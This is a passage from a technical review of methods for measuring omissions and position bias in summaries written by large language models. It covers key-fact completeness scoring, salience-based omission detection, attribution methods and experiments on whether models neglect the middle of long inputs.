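Song and colleagues tested these scores on news summaries for which people had listed key facts and marked which ones each summary contained. FineSurE's completeness scores, with GPT-4 as the judge, had a correlation of 0.69 with the human scores when people wrote the key facts and 0.57 when GPT-4 extracted them. ROUGE-1, an older measure that counts words shared with a reference summary, reached 0.48. G-Eval has GPT-4 rate the whole summary on four broad qualities. Completeness is not one of them, so the team used the coherence rating as the nearest equivalent, and it reached 0.31. FineSurE also did better than versions of G-Eval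 that the team had adapted to rate completeness, which suggests that listing facts and checking them one by one works better than asking for a general impression.

Even with a list of key facts, people can disagree about whether a fact is covered. One summary of a murder case said that DNA evidence had revealed strangulation, and one of the ten key facts was that prosecutors say there is evidence. The human annotators counted the fact as covered, perhaps because the summary mentions evidence. FineSurE counted it as missing, which is also defensible, since the summary doesn't mention prosecutors. Because of that one disagreement, the summary's coverage was 80 percent according to the annotators and 70 percent according to FineSurE. Across the whole dataset, Krippendorff's alpha for individual key facts, on which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.65 between FineSurE and the annotators and 0.66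 among the annotators themselves. All of this evidence comes from news articles, which are much shorter and better organized than hospital records or public consultations.

### Scoring salience and coverage separately

OmitEHR scores the sentences of the source instead of using a prepared list. To create training data, Lin and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare each sentence in a patient's notes with the clinician's summary. It labelled the sentence 0 if its content was absent from the summary, 1 if the summary reflected it indirectly and 2 if the summary stated it directly. A much smaller model then learned to predict which sentences would get a 1 or a 2. It uses the wording of a sentence, the sentences around it and features such as its section heading and how often it recurs in the notes.

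When a language model has summarized a new patient's stay, OmitEHR works in three steps:

1. The small model gives every sentence in the notes a salience score between 0 and 1.
2. The software keeps the K sentences with the highest scores. Lin and colleagues set K at 100.
3. An LLM judge, a language model that scores the output of another, compares each of these sentences with the summary and labels its coverage 0, 1 or 2.

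Candidate omissions = the K most salient sentences ∩ the sentences with a coverage of 0

A sentence such as "All other systems reviewed and are negative" should get a low salience score and drop out at the second step, so its absence from the summary doesn't count. A sentence about sudden kidney failure should reach the third step, and it becomes a candidate if the summary contains nothing about the kidneys.

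Lin and colleagues tested the salience scores using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen salient sentence ranks above a randomly chosen non-salient one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. OmitEHR reached 0.828, compared with 0.806 for GPT-5-mini when it judged salience directly. Ranking sentences only by their position in the record gave 0.537, so clinicians did not simply favour one end of the record, though this test would miss a preference for both ends over the middle. The correct answers were GPT-5-mini's own labels, which agreed only moderately with those of clinicians, so 0.828 does not measure agreement with doctors.

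A review by two clinicians provides better evidence. For each of 25 hospital stays, they independently looked at the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions each from OmitEHR and from a version that used GPT-5-mini to score salience. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of OmitEHR's 250 candidates as meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 71. For the GPT-5-mini version, the figures were 83 and 17. The clinicians did not know which system had produced a candidate, so the comparison is fair. The totals are less certain, because Lin and colleagues included no decoys to test how readily the clinicians would accept a candidate that wasn't an omission.

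The review also can't show how many omissions OmitEHR missed. On average, the top 100 sentences contained 52 percent of the sentences labelled salient in a patient's record, and the judge never checks sentences outside the top 100. A higher K would catch more omissions, but it would cost more to run and give clinicians a longer list to read.

Checking one summary took 17.7 seconds and cost $0.03 with GPT-5-mini as the coverage judge, or 19.5 seconds and $0.13 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Having the same language models score the salience of every sentence cost 5.6 to 6.7 times as much. The difference should grow with longer records, because OmitEHR makes at most K coverage checks.

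### Changing the source to test the summary

In COVERAGE-TRACE, Karkehabadi and colleagues change a fact in the source and measure how much the change affects the probability of the summary, without using a judge to check whether the summary contains the fact. The method uses the token probabilities described in the first section, which a language model can also calculate for an existing summary, whoever wrote it.

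Suppose we want to know whether a summary covers the length of the bridge closure. We replace "six months" with "four months" in the report and change nothing else. A language model then computes the probability of the same summary twice, once given the original report and once given the altered one. If the summary includes "for six months", it fits the altered report less well, so its probability should drop. The probability should stay about the same if the summary doesn't mention how long the closure lasts.

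For a source X, an altered source X′ and a summary S of n tokens, the calculation is:

ℓ(S | X) = (1/n) × [log P(s₁ | X) + log P(s₂ | X, s₁) + … + log P(sₙ | X, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)]

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

Dividing by n keeps long summaries from scoring lower merely because they contain more tokens. A large Δ suggests that the summary covers the fact, and a small one suggests an omission. Since the result may depend on the replacement, Karkehabadi and colleagues average Δ over up to three replacements, such as two thirds, one half and one third for "nearly three quarters".

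The method was tested on 80 pairs of summaries of meeting transcripts. One summary in each pair contained a chosen fact, and the other was the same text with that fact removed or made vague. AUROC ranged from 0.764 to 0.825 across the four open models used to calculate the probabilities. The best method that checked the summary for the fact reached 0.640, although some of these methods were the team's own approximations of published tools.

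Further tests confirmed that the method responds to the chosen fact rather than to any edit. When the team used replacements from other examples, AUROC fell almost to chance (0.533 to 0.553). Deleting the fact from the source worked about as well as replacing it, so devising plausible alternatives may be unnecessary. With a single replacement, the method did best on quantities (0.888) and worst on the reasons for decisions (0.719), though each of these groups contained only about 20 pairs.

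The main weakness is that the score also changes when the source is reworded without changing its meaning. In one pair of summaries, replacing "simple" with "complex" in the source correctly identified the summary that contained the fact. Replacing it with the synonym "straightforward" should have had little effect on either summary, but it reversed their order. When Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the average effect of such harmless rewrites, AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. Much of the original result therefore seems to come from words that the summary shares with the source. This could be a serious problem for abstractive summaries, which often express a fact in new words.

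The test also covered only excerpts of up to 3,500 characters, so it gives no information about long documents. Someone still has to choose which facts to test, so COVERAGE-TRACE needs an outside standard of salience.

### Why summaries must be equally long

Adding a sentence to a summary can raise its completeness but can't lower it, and a summary that copies the entire source will score 100 percent on any list of key facts from that source. If one model covers four of eight key facts in 50 words and another covers six in 100 words, the second may have selected content better, or its summary may cover more only because it is longer. The comparison of Dutch discharge summaries in the previous section has this problem, since the models' summaries were less complete than the physicians' but also about 40 percent shorter.

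Differences in length can also look like bias. If two models rank the views in a consultation in the same order, with the most common first, but one writes 50 words and the other 200, the shorter summary will contain fewer of the rare views. Its model will therefore appear to neglect them more.

Dividing coverage by the number of words to correct for length favours short summaries, because the most important facts usually need only a few sentences and later sentences add less. Trimming the longer summary is worse. Many summaries follow the order of the source, so cutting the end of one tends to remove content from the end of the source and make the summary seem to have a lead bias. The safest approach is to ask every model for the same number of words, check that the summaries are that length, and report the lengths along with the scores.

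Some scoring methods account for length. The pyramid score compares a summary only with others that have the same number of units. FineSurE reports conciseness alongside completeness, which reveals padding but doesn't correct for it. Song and colleagues scored news summaries from eight models. GPT-4-turbo's were the most complete and GPT-4o's the most concise, but GPT-4o's were less complete than those of the older GPT-3.5-turbo. The penalty that Schumacher and colleagues use doesn't adjust for length. By their count, GPT-4's summaries omitted an average of 3.7 facts and Llama 2 70B's omitted 9.8, but a model could improve on either figure by writing more. GPT-4 was also the judge in that comparison.

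### Can the scorers notice what is missing?

Most of these methods use an LLM judge, which may have the same weaknesses as the models it scores. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, tested whether the order of the source documents affects how GPT-4o judges faithfulness. They took summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful, and moved the documents most similar to each summary to the top, middle or bottom of the input. The correct answer stayed the same because only the order of the documents changed.

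On a set of 90 news summaries, the judge's balanced accuracy still rose 7.8 points, from 52.2 percent in the original order to 60.0 percent with the most relevant documents first. (Balanced accuracy averages the results for faithful and unfaithful summaries, so guessing gives 50 percent.) Reordering improved the judge here, but it would not have affected a reliable judge. With only 90 summaries, a few changed verdicts can move the accuracy by several points. The largest shift in each of the other four datasets was between 2.4 and 6.0 points. Three of those datasets consisted of scientific articles, where moving the sections also breaks the flow of the text.

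On average, the judge was least accurate when the most relevant documents were in the middle. This is especially a problem for research on omission, because a judge that uses the middle of a long source less may overlook the omissions that a study of middle neglect is meant to count. Wan and colleagues recommend scoring a summary against each document separately and keeping the highest score. Across eight datasets, this lowered average accuracy only from 64.1 to 63.3 percent and prevented document order from affecting the score. For coverage, a list of key facts offers similar protection, because the judge needs only the list and the short summary.

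A more basic doubt is whether language models can notice missing text. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. Scores were on the F1 scale, which reaches 100 only if a model lists every missing line and no others. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71.2, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning at 69.6. GPT-4o scored 42.0. On the code, no model scored above 40.

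The same models found added text far more easily than deleted text. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from *Harry Potter*, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code. When lines were deleted, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning scored only 73.5 on poems and 35.7 on code, and the other two models did worse. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that a single dropped warning would be hard for them to find.

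Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the tokens in its input when it generates the next one. The model can attend to the tokens of an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves none. To test this, they put a "missing line" marker wherever they had removed something. Claude's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. The result fits their explanation, but the marker also shows where each gap is, which would make the task easier whatever the cause.

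These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The task is also artificial, since a short program could solve it by comparing the two texts line by line. Finding an omission in a summary is probably harder, because a summary rewords the source and is meant to leave most of it out.

Fox and colleagues tested the harder task on clinical notes. They created 298 pairs in which one note lacked a fact found in the other, and 202 pairs in which one note had an added or altered fact. They then counted how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score. A judge that always picked one of the two at random would do so half the time. Across eight ways of setting up the judge, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. When a judge was given a single note, as it would be in a hospital, no setup flagged incomplete notes reliably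 more often than perfect ones.

Rewording the question, taking a vote among several answers and optimizing the prompt automatically changed how often the judges flagged notes, but didn't make them better at telling the two kinds of note apart. An open question such as "Is anything missing?" gives the model nothing specific to look for. Physicians don't seem to share this weakness, since in an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, they caught planted omissions about as often as planted factual errors.

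Performance improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note. This resembles the key-fact method. FineSurE's judge already had a list of facts, which helps explain why it agreed so well with people on individual facts. A version that checked each fact separately detected 24.6 percent of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of the complete ones. A version that did everything in a single prompt detected 36.9 percent and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent. The team built both detectors, and both missed most of the incomplete notes, so passing either one is weak evidence that a note is complete.

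Neither version could handle facts that appear more than once in a note. If a finding is missing from the physical examination record but the doctor's conclusion still refers to it, it passes a check for its presence, even though it is missing from the place where the next doctor would look. In the complete notes that Fox and colleagues started from, 32 percent of the facts appeared in more than one place.

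## What position bias is and how it is measured

A coverage score doesn't show whether the content missing from a summary comes mostly from one part of the source. To find out, a researcher has to trace the summary's content back to its place in the source and decide what pattern an unbiased summarizer would produce. Studies that did this in different ways have reached opposite conclusions about the same model on the same collection of articles.

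### When favouring the opening is reasonable

Position bias is the tendency to select content for its place in the input rather than its meaning. A model can favour the beginning (lead bias), favour the end, or use the middle less than both ends (middle neglect).

A summary can draw mostly on the opening without being biased. Journalists usually put the main point first and the details later, a structure called the inverted pyramid, so a summarizer that judges every sentence on its content will still choose many early ones. Position can be a very good guide to importance. According to *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, Kupiec and colleagues used position and sentence length as a baseline in 1995 and found that adding content features made the results slightly worse.

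If the report on Mill Bridge opens with the closure, a model that includes the closure because it matters will write the same summary as one that includes it because it comes first. To distinguish the two models, researchers have to move the closure further down the report and check whether each summary still includes it.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) similarly defines position bias as sensitivity to where information appears, beyond its content. Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra (2024), in *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models*, use a narrower definition. They count a summary as biased only if it relies overwhelmingly on parts of the source that human-written summaries do not use. By that definition, a program that copied the first three sentences of every news article would be unbiased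 as long as the human summaries also drew on the openings, even though it would fail the test of moving the closure.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is even use of the source. Ravaut and colleagues divided each source into 20 parts of equal length in words, so even use would mean taking 5 percent of the summary's content from each. A departure from 5 percent shows which parts the content came from, but not whether the choice was poor. Few editors would want even use in a summary of a news article, because it would give the last paragraph as much weight as the first.

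A second baseline is the set of positions that human reference summaries draw on. If a model uses the openings of news articles more than people do, the inverted pyramid alone doesn't explain the difference. However, people may have biases of their own, and some references can't be clearly traced to a position in the source. In XSum, a widely used collection of BBC articles, the reference is the article's own introductory sentence, which the source text leaves out. Annotators in *Source Identification in Abstractive Summarization* (Suhara and Alikaniotis, 2024) judged that 51.7 percent of these references could not be written from the rest of the article, and that another 18.1 percent could be written only in part.

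Comparing summaries with human references can also lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing them with even use of the source. In *Not Lost After All*, Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues (2025) measured where in the source the content of summaries came from, on a scale from 0 (the start) to 1 (the end). On CNN/DailyMail, another news collection, the average position was 0.32 for the human references and 0.36 to 0.42 for five language models. The models therefore differed from the references but were closer to 0.5, the average that even use would give. Rahimi and colleagues interpret this as more balanced use of the source.

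Only the third baseline, invariance under reordering, separates the effect of position from the effect of content. The researcher gives the model the same documents in different orders, and any consistent change in the summaries must come from the order. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, did this with 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one supportive, one neutral and one opposed. Each set has six possible orders, and each article appears in each position twice, so differences between the articles average out. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an overview for every order, and Ma measured how closely it resembled each article.

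The result depended on the measure. BERTScore compares texts by representing each word in context as a list of numbers, so it can detect some paraphrases. On this measure, the overview was 0.021 to 0.038 points more similar to an article when that article came first than when it came second or third. ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of shared words, showed no significant effect, and neither did a measure of factual support. Ma's test treated all the scores as independent, although each article contributed six, so differences between articles may have hidden smaller effects of order.

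Huang and colleagues also varied whether a left-wing, centrist or right-wing article came first. Word-overlap scores typically changed by less than 0.02, but a score for the whole summary could stay almost the same even if the share of content from each article changed.

Rahimi and colleagues joined two unrelated documents, had models summarize them in both orders, and counted how many sentences of one document each summary drew on. They tested five models on two collections of news articles and one of chat dialogues. The count changed significantly in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and collection, and in 11 of those the models used the document more when it came second. The largest increase was from 4.58 to 5.42 sentences, for Mistral-7B on CNN/DailyMail. The prompt asked for the key point of each article, which probably limited the effect.

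Rahimi and colleagues also checked which parts of each document the models used. In 27 of 30 tests, reversing the order of the documents made no significant difference, which they describe as 90 percent positional stability. This is evidence that the models used similar parts of a document wherever it appeared, but a model can do that and still give one document less space.

Reordering works only with separate documents, and the instructions still affect what the test measures. Ravaut and colleagues moved one relevant document to different positions in the input, but they labelled it as relevant and told the model to summarize only that document. This tests whether a model can use text at a given position, but not whether it would select that text without being told to.

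### Tracing a summary back to its source

Comparing a summary with even use of the source or with a human reference requires attribution, which means matching each summary sentence to the source sentences it came from. The simplest method is to find word pairs that appear in both texts. Ravaut and colleagues listed every distinct pair of neighbouring words in a summary, such as "Mill Bridge", found all its occurrences in the source and calculated what share fell in each of the 20 parts. This method misses paraphrases. For example, no pair matches if the summary has "the council will close the bridge" and the source has "the crossing will shut". A pair such as "Mill Bridge" may also occur throughout the report, in which case every part gets credit for it.

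Ravaut and colleagues used a second method, greedy ROUGE matching, to reduce the problem of repeated pairs. It builds up a set of source sentences that together resemble the summary:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. Add the source sentence that most improves the ROUGE-1 F1 score between the set and the summary. This score rewards the set for containing the summary's words and penalizes it for containing others.
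3. Repeat until no further sentence improves the score.
4. Record which tenth of the source each chosen sentence came from.

This method still relies on shared words. It can also miss sentences that repeat a fact, because a second mention of the closure may add nothing to the score once the set includes the first.

Entailment methods instead test whether a source sentence supports a summary sentence. A model trained to judge whether one text follows from another scores each pair, and the researcher can treat the highest-scoring source sentence as the summary sentence's origin. Such a model can distinguish "the bridge will stay open" from "the bridge will not stay open", which share almost all their words. But when a summary sentence combines facts from two source sentences, neither source sentence fully supports it. Ma used SummaC, an entailment-based score, to measure factual support, and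 suggests that the score did not detect the effect of order because overviews rarely preserve explicit sentences from an article.

Rahimi and colleagues used a cross-encoder, a model that processes a summary sentence and a source sentence together and scores how similar they are in meaning. Other methods encode each sentence separately and compare the results, so they cannot relate individual words in one sentence to words in the other as they encode them. For each summary sentence, the procedure is:

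1. Score the summary sentence against every source sentence.
2. Rank the scores and find the largest drop between neighbours, the "elbow".
3. From the sentences above the elbow, keep those that score more than half a standard deviation above the mean of all the scores.
4. If none qualifies, keep the sentence with the highest score.

For example, six source sentences might score 0.85, 0.70, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10. The largest drop comes after the second. The mean is 0.40 and the standard deviation about 0.28, so the threshold is 0.54, and the method keeps the first two sentences. A fixed threshold of 0.80 would have kept only the first. Adjusting the threshold to the scores matters because heavily reworded summaries get low scores throughout.

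### How well attribution agrees with people

Rahimi and colleagues tested the cross-encoder on judgments that Suhara and Alikaniotis had collected. Annotators read a news article and its summary, then marked every sentence in the article that would be valuable in writing the summary. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.8. In the table, precision is the share of a method's chosen sentences that the annotators had also marked.

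| Method | Precision on XSum | Precision on CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Shared word pairs | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Cross-encoder | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The annotators marked about a third of the sentences in the XSum articles, so choosing sentences at random would give a precision of roughly 0.3. Matching by word pairs does better, but half of its matches are wrong. One reason is that over 80 percent of the word pairs in XSum references don't occur in the article.

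Precision doesn't count the source sentences a method misses. One XSum summary said that prominent Liberal Democrats had lost three strongholds in the Highlands and Islands, and the annotators traced it to the first and fourth sentences of the article. The word-pair method found only the ninth, which also mentioned the Liberal Democrats. The cross-encoder found only the fourth, which gave it 100 percent precision even though it missed the first. If such misses are common, they will distort a study of lead bias.

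The validation covers English news articles of about ten to twelve sentences, with summaries written by journalists or by PEGASUS, a summarizer that predates today's large language models. It doesn't measure the cross-encoder's accuracy on scientific papers, which have many more sentences that could match by accident.

Rahimi and colleagues compared the cross-encoder only with word pairs and BERTScore. Suhara and Alikaniotis had tested a method that removes one source sentence at a time and measures how much less probable the summary becomes. COVERAGE-TRACE makes a similar measurement with altered facts. For PEGASUS summaries of XSum articles, the removal method ranked source sentences better than the best similarity-based method (0.775 against 0.702, where 1 is perfect). On CNN/DailyMail, where summaries copy more of the article's wording, it did worse than the best similarity-based method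 (0.814 against 0.854).

The choice of attribution method can reverse a finding. Chhabra and colleagues matched sentences by their shared words, giving rare words more weight. They found that XSum references drew evenly on the whole article, while GPT-3.5 and two other language models favoured the opening. Matching with the cross-encoder instead gave the references an average position of 0.31 and GPT-3.5's summaries 0.37, so the model used the opening less than the references did. The references share few words with the articles, so word matching may scatter their content almost at random and make it look evenly spread.

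Chhabra and colleagues tried a second matching method, and their measure of bias for Llama-2 on Reddit posts barely changed, from 0.044 to 0.046. But both methods counted shared words, so the agreement is little evidence of how well they handle paraphrases.

### Measuring the distance between two patterns

After attribution assigns a share to each part of the source, the researcher compares the model's shares with the baseline. Chhabra and colleagues divided each article into ten segments and used the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. This is the least work needed to turn one set of shares into the other by moving amounts between segments, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves.

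Suppose a model takes its content from five equal bins of the source in shares of 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4, and the baseline is even use. The running total adds up the shares from the first bin onwards:

| Bin | Model's share | Even share | Model's running total | Even running total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
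| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Distance = width of a bin × sum of the differences = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

The average position does not show this pattern. The bins are centred at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the average is 0.5 for both the model and even use, because the extra content from the beginning balances the extra content from the end. An average near the middle is therefore not evidence that a model uses content from the middle.

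Different kinds of bias can produce the same distance. Shares of 0.35, 0.25, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.1 are also 0.12 from even use, but they show lead bias, with an average position of 0.38. A researcher has to look at the shares to tell the two patterns apart.

Attribution errors also affect the distance. Rahimi and colleagues used the same measure to compare each method's results with the annotators' choices. On XSum, the distance was 0.05 for the cross-encoder and 0.14 for word pairs, which is more than the effect in the example above.

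### The PoSum-Bench score

*PoSum-Bench* (Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues, 2025) measures position bias in conversation summaries by looking at which sentences a summary skips. The method doesn't need human-written reference summaries, which many kinds of conversation lack. It scores how close each conversation sentence is in meaning to every summary sentence and keeps the highest score. After the scores are rescaled, a sentence counts as skipped if its score is more than one standard deviation below the conversation's average. A skipped sentence is therefore poorly represented compared with the rest, but not necessarily absent from the summary.

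For a conversation of n sentences, k of them skipped, the leading score is:

Leading score = (1/k) × sum over skipped sentences of w × [ln(p + 2) ÷ ln(n + 1)] ÷ [ln(i + 2) ÷ ln(k + 1)]

Here p is the sentence's position in the conversation, i is its place in the list of skipped sentences (both counted from 0), and w is a weight that grows with its length. The score rises when the skipped sentences come late, since a summary that skips the end favours the beginning. The recency score is the same calculation counted from the end. The two scores give the direction and size of the bias:

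Direction = leading if the leading score is higher, recency if the recency score is higher

Size = |leading score − recency score| × ln(e + number of tokens in the conversation)

The table applies the formula to a conversation of ten equally long sentences, two of which the summary skips.

| Skipped sentences | Leading score | Recency score | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth and tenth | 0.63 | 0.23 | Leading |
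| First and second | 0.23 | 0.63 | Recency |
| Fifth and sixth | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| First and tenth | 0.36 | 0.36 | None |

The score detects a preference for one end, but it can't measure neglect of the middle, because a summary that skips the middle gets the same score as one that skips both ends.

Sun and colleagues tested the score on artificial summaries copied from known parts of conversations. In short English conversations, it labelled 82 percent of summaries taken from the first 35 percent of the text as leading, and 78 percent of those from the last 35 percent as recency. Summaries taken at random from the middle split almost evenly, with 48.8 percent leading and 45.2 percent recency, which Sun and colleagues see as confirmation that the score is neutral. But the average size of the bias was 1.96 for these summaries, higher than for those from the beginning (1.55) or the end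 (1.51), so most of them received a strong score in one direction or the other.

The weights may be partly responsible because they grow exponentially with the number of words in a sentence. A skipped sentence of 20 words counts about 148 times as much as one of 15, so the position of the longest skipped sentence can determine the result.

Scores also can't be compared between short and long conversations, because the weights already add up to 1 and dividing by k again shrinks the score as the number of skipped sentences grows. Artificial summaries that always used the first 35 percent of the text scored 1.55 in short conversations but only 0.09 in the longest group. Ten open models scored 1.34 to 1.62 on short conversations and about 0.03 on the longest ones, but this doesn't show that they used long conversations more evenly. Sun and colleagues urge caution about the drop, because a summary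 that covers little of a long conversation may not reveal which parts the model prefers.

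## Is the middle of long inputs left out?

The claim that language models neglect the middle of long inputs comes from research on question answering. In experiments from 2023 that Li and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5's accuracy could drop by more than 20 points when the document with the answer was in the middle of the input. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, high when that document was at the beginning, low in the middle and higher again at the end.

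Researchers have since looked for the same shape in summaries, but with different measures. Some measure how much of a summary's content comes from the middle of the input, some check how accurate that content is, and some move important content to the middle to see whether the summary gets worse. A model can do badly on one measure and well on another, which partly explains why their findings disagree.

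### Summaries that draw on both ends

Ravaut and colleagues tested six models, including Llama 2, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, on ten collections of news, chats, scientific papers, screenplays and other texts. They first counted the word pairs that each summary shared with its source. The models' summaries drew more heavily on the first fifth of the source than human reference summaries did. This result is hard to interpret for long sources, because the models received only the text that fit into their context windows.

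They therefore did a second analysis using only the text that fit in each model's window, and matched sentences instead of word pairs. The first and last tenths of the window supplied far more sentences than the tenths in between. All the models showed a clear U shape on medical papers and screenplays. On two other collections, changing how the software picks each token made little difference to which parts the models used.

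The preference for the last tenth of the input is the strongest part of this evidence. The models' context windows for long sources ranged from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, so a paper that fit into one window could be cut off halfway in another. Text that happens to come just before a cut is not especially important, but the models still favoured it.

Ravaut and colleagues also found that summaries of long sources shared fewer facts with the reference when the important content came later. The correlations were weak, averaging between −0.15 and −0.21 depending on the model. They also don't isolate the middle, because the researchers averaged the positions of each source's important content, so a source with key facts at both ends looked the same as one with all its key facts in the middle.

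The experiment that moved one relevant document through the input gives more direct evidence. Each input contained five news articles or seven scientific abstracts, all but the relevant one taken from an unrelated example. Scores dropped noticeably when the relevant document was neither first nor last, but the pattern differed between models. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 did well when the document was at either end, Xgen-7B and Mistral-7B mainly when it was at the beginning, and Flan-UL2 mainly when it was at the end. When it was in the middle, GPT-3.5's summaries stayed coherent but became less informative and less faithful to it. Since the relevant document stayed the same, its position must have caused the drop. However, the prompt labelled that document, so the models did not have to select it.

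In a further experiment, Ravaut and colleagues kept the first and last documents and replaced those in between with unrelated ones. Scores fell only moderately, and they concluded that models "largely ignore the middle". The table gives their results for sets of five news articles from Multi-News, scored by how many facts each summary shares with the reference summary.

| Articles in the input | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | GPT-3.5 |
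|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 19.06 | 17.03 | 18.45 |
| First and last only | 15.88 | 14.99 | 15.85 |
| First and last, with three unrelated articles between them | 12.39 | 12.50 | 15.33 |

These figures support a weaker conclusion, because removing the middle articles lowered the scores by 12 to 17 percent, so the models had been using them. Adding unrelated articles lowered the scores further, which would not happen if the models ignored the middle of the input. The loss is still small for three articles out of five. Neglect could explain this, but articles about the same event also repeat each other, so the first and last may already contain most of the facts in the reference summary.

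Ravaut and colleagues also assembled MiddleSum, a set of 225 long sources whose reference summaries use nothing from the first 1,200 words. The models scored noticeably lower on it than on the full collections, which shows that they do worse when the opening contains nothing important. The result is weaker evidence about the middle, because the important content could also be at the end of a source or outside the smaller context windows.

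### Errors about the middle

Wan and colleagues studied whether summaries are less accurate about documents in the middle of the input. Six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, summarized inputs of five or ten documents. When the input was a scientific paper, each section counted as a document. The researchers scored the summaries with MiniCheck, a relatively small model that checks whether a document supports a sentence.

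Scoring a whole summary against each document would mix accuracy with coverage. Wan and colleagues give the example of five documents and a five-sentence summary in which each sentence correctly reports a different document. Each document supports only one sentence in five, so it would get a score of 20 percent, even though the summary contains no errors. To avoid this, they used the following procedure:

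1. Score each summary sentence against every document.
2. Keep only the highest score and credit it to the document that produced it.
3. Compare the scores credited to documents at each position.

In the example, every document now gets 100 percent, but leaving a document out no longer lowers a summary's score. If no sentence is about the third document, that document gets no score, and if one sentence is about it, the score depends only on whether that sentence is correct. A dip in the middle therefore means that models make more mistakes when they write about middle documents, not that they write about them less.

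Coverage may still affect the averages. A hallucinated sentence is credited to whichever document scores highest, even if none supports it. If these sentences are spread evenly across the documents, they make up a larger share of the sentences credited to a rarely used document and lower its average more. Wan and colleagues repeated the analysis with a separate model that matches summary sentences to source sentences and got curves with similar shapes, which makes hallucinations a less likely explanation for the dip.

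Most models were least faithful to the middle documents on Multi-News and on papers from arXiv and PubMed. The Mixtral models' faithfulness was skewed more towards the beginning. On Multi-XScience, where inputs averaged only about 800 words, faithfulness was usually highest at the beginning. On DiverseSumm, a collection of news about the same events, the curve of faithfulness by position was closer to a straight line. Wan and colleagues attribute this partly to the prompt, which asked the model to bring the articles together.

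The longest inputs came from SummHay, each containing 100 documents and about 88,000 words. GPT-4o and Claude Opus were less faithful to the middle documents, but even at this length Gemini 1.5 Pro was more faithful to them. Its average faithfulness, however, was the lowest of the three.

Wan and colleagues also ran an analysis without the step that removes coverage and found either a U shape or a preference for the beginning, depending on the collection. This is the part of their work that supports Ravaut and colleagues on omission.

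In a direct test of the effect of position, GPT-4o summarized the documents with the most important ones first, in the middle or last. A document counted as more important the more similar it was to the reference summary. The table shows the faithfulness of the whole summary, where 100 is perfect.

| Collection | Original order | Important first | Important in the middle | Important last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
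| arXiv | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| Multi-News | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Multi-XScience | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The middle was the worst place for important documents on Multi-News and Multi-XScience. On the two collections of papers, the middle was the best place, but by about a point at most. Reordering a paper's sections also disrupts its argument. On SummHay, summaries were slightly more faithful with important documents in the middle than at the beginning, and far more faithful with them at the end.

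Wan and colleagues report that scores changed most when the important documents were placed in the middle, by an average of 4.3 points from the original order, compared with 3.4 for the beginning and 3.2 for the end. The 4.3-point average counts gains as well as losses, including the improvements on scientific papers. Scores average 80.9 with the important documents first, 80.6 in the middle and 85.5 last. The experiment is good evidence that order affects accuracy, but only weak evidence that the middle is the worst position.

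Researchers suspect that models shift their focus towards the end as inputs grow. When they added documents to an input one at a time, faithfulness on arXiv and PubMed fell at first and then recovered. The SummHay results fit this explanation, although each added document also changed what the model had to summarize.

### The case that models do use the middle

Rahimi and colleagues argue that the fault earlier studies found in models came from the studies' own method, which matched texts by shared words. When Rahimi and colleagues matched by meaning with a cross-encoder, five models typically took 7 to 12 percent less from the beginnings of news articles and chats than the human reference summaries did, and 5 to 9 percent more from the middle and later sections. They call this "rational information seeking".

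These sources were short, with average lengths from 176 tokens for the chats to 995 for CNN/DailyMail. The results are good evidence that not every summary follows a U shape, but the original concern was about long inputs.

Their reordering experiment has a similar limit. It used only two documents, so there was no middle document to neglect, though the order still usually changed how much of each one the models used. The experiment gives some evidence about the point where the documents meet. If models neglected that point, they would use the end of a document less when it came first and the beginning less when it came second. Instead, they mostly used the same parts of a document in either order. But the inputs were short, since even two CNN/DailyMail articles together average only about 2,000 tokens.

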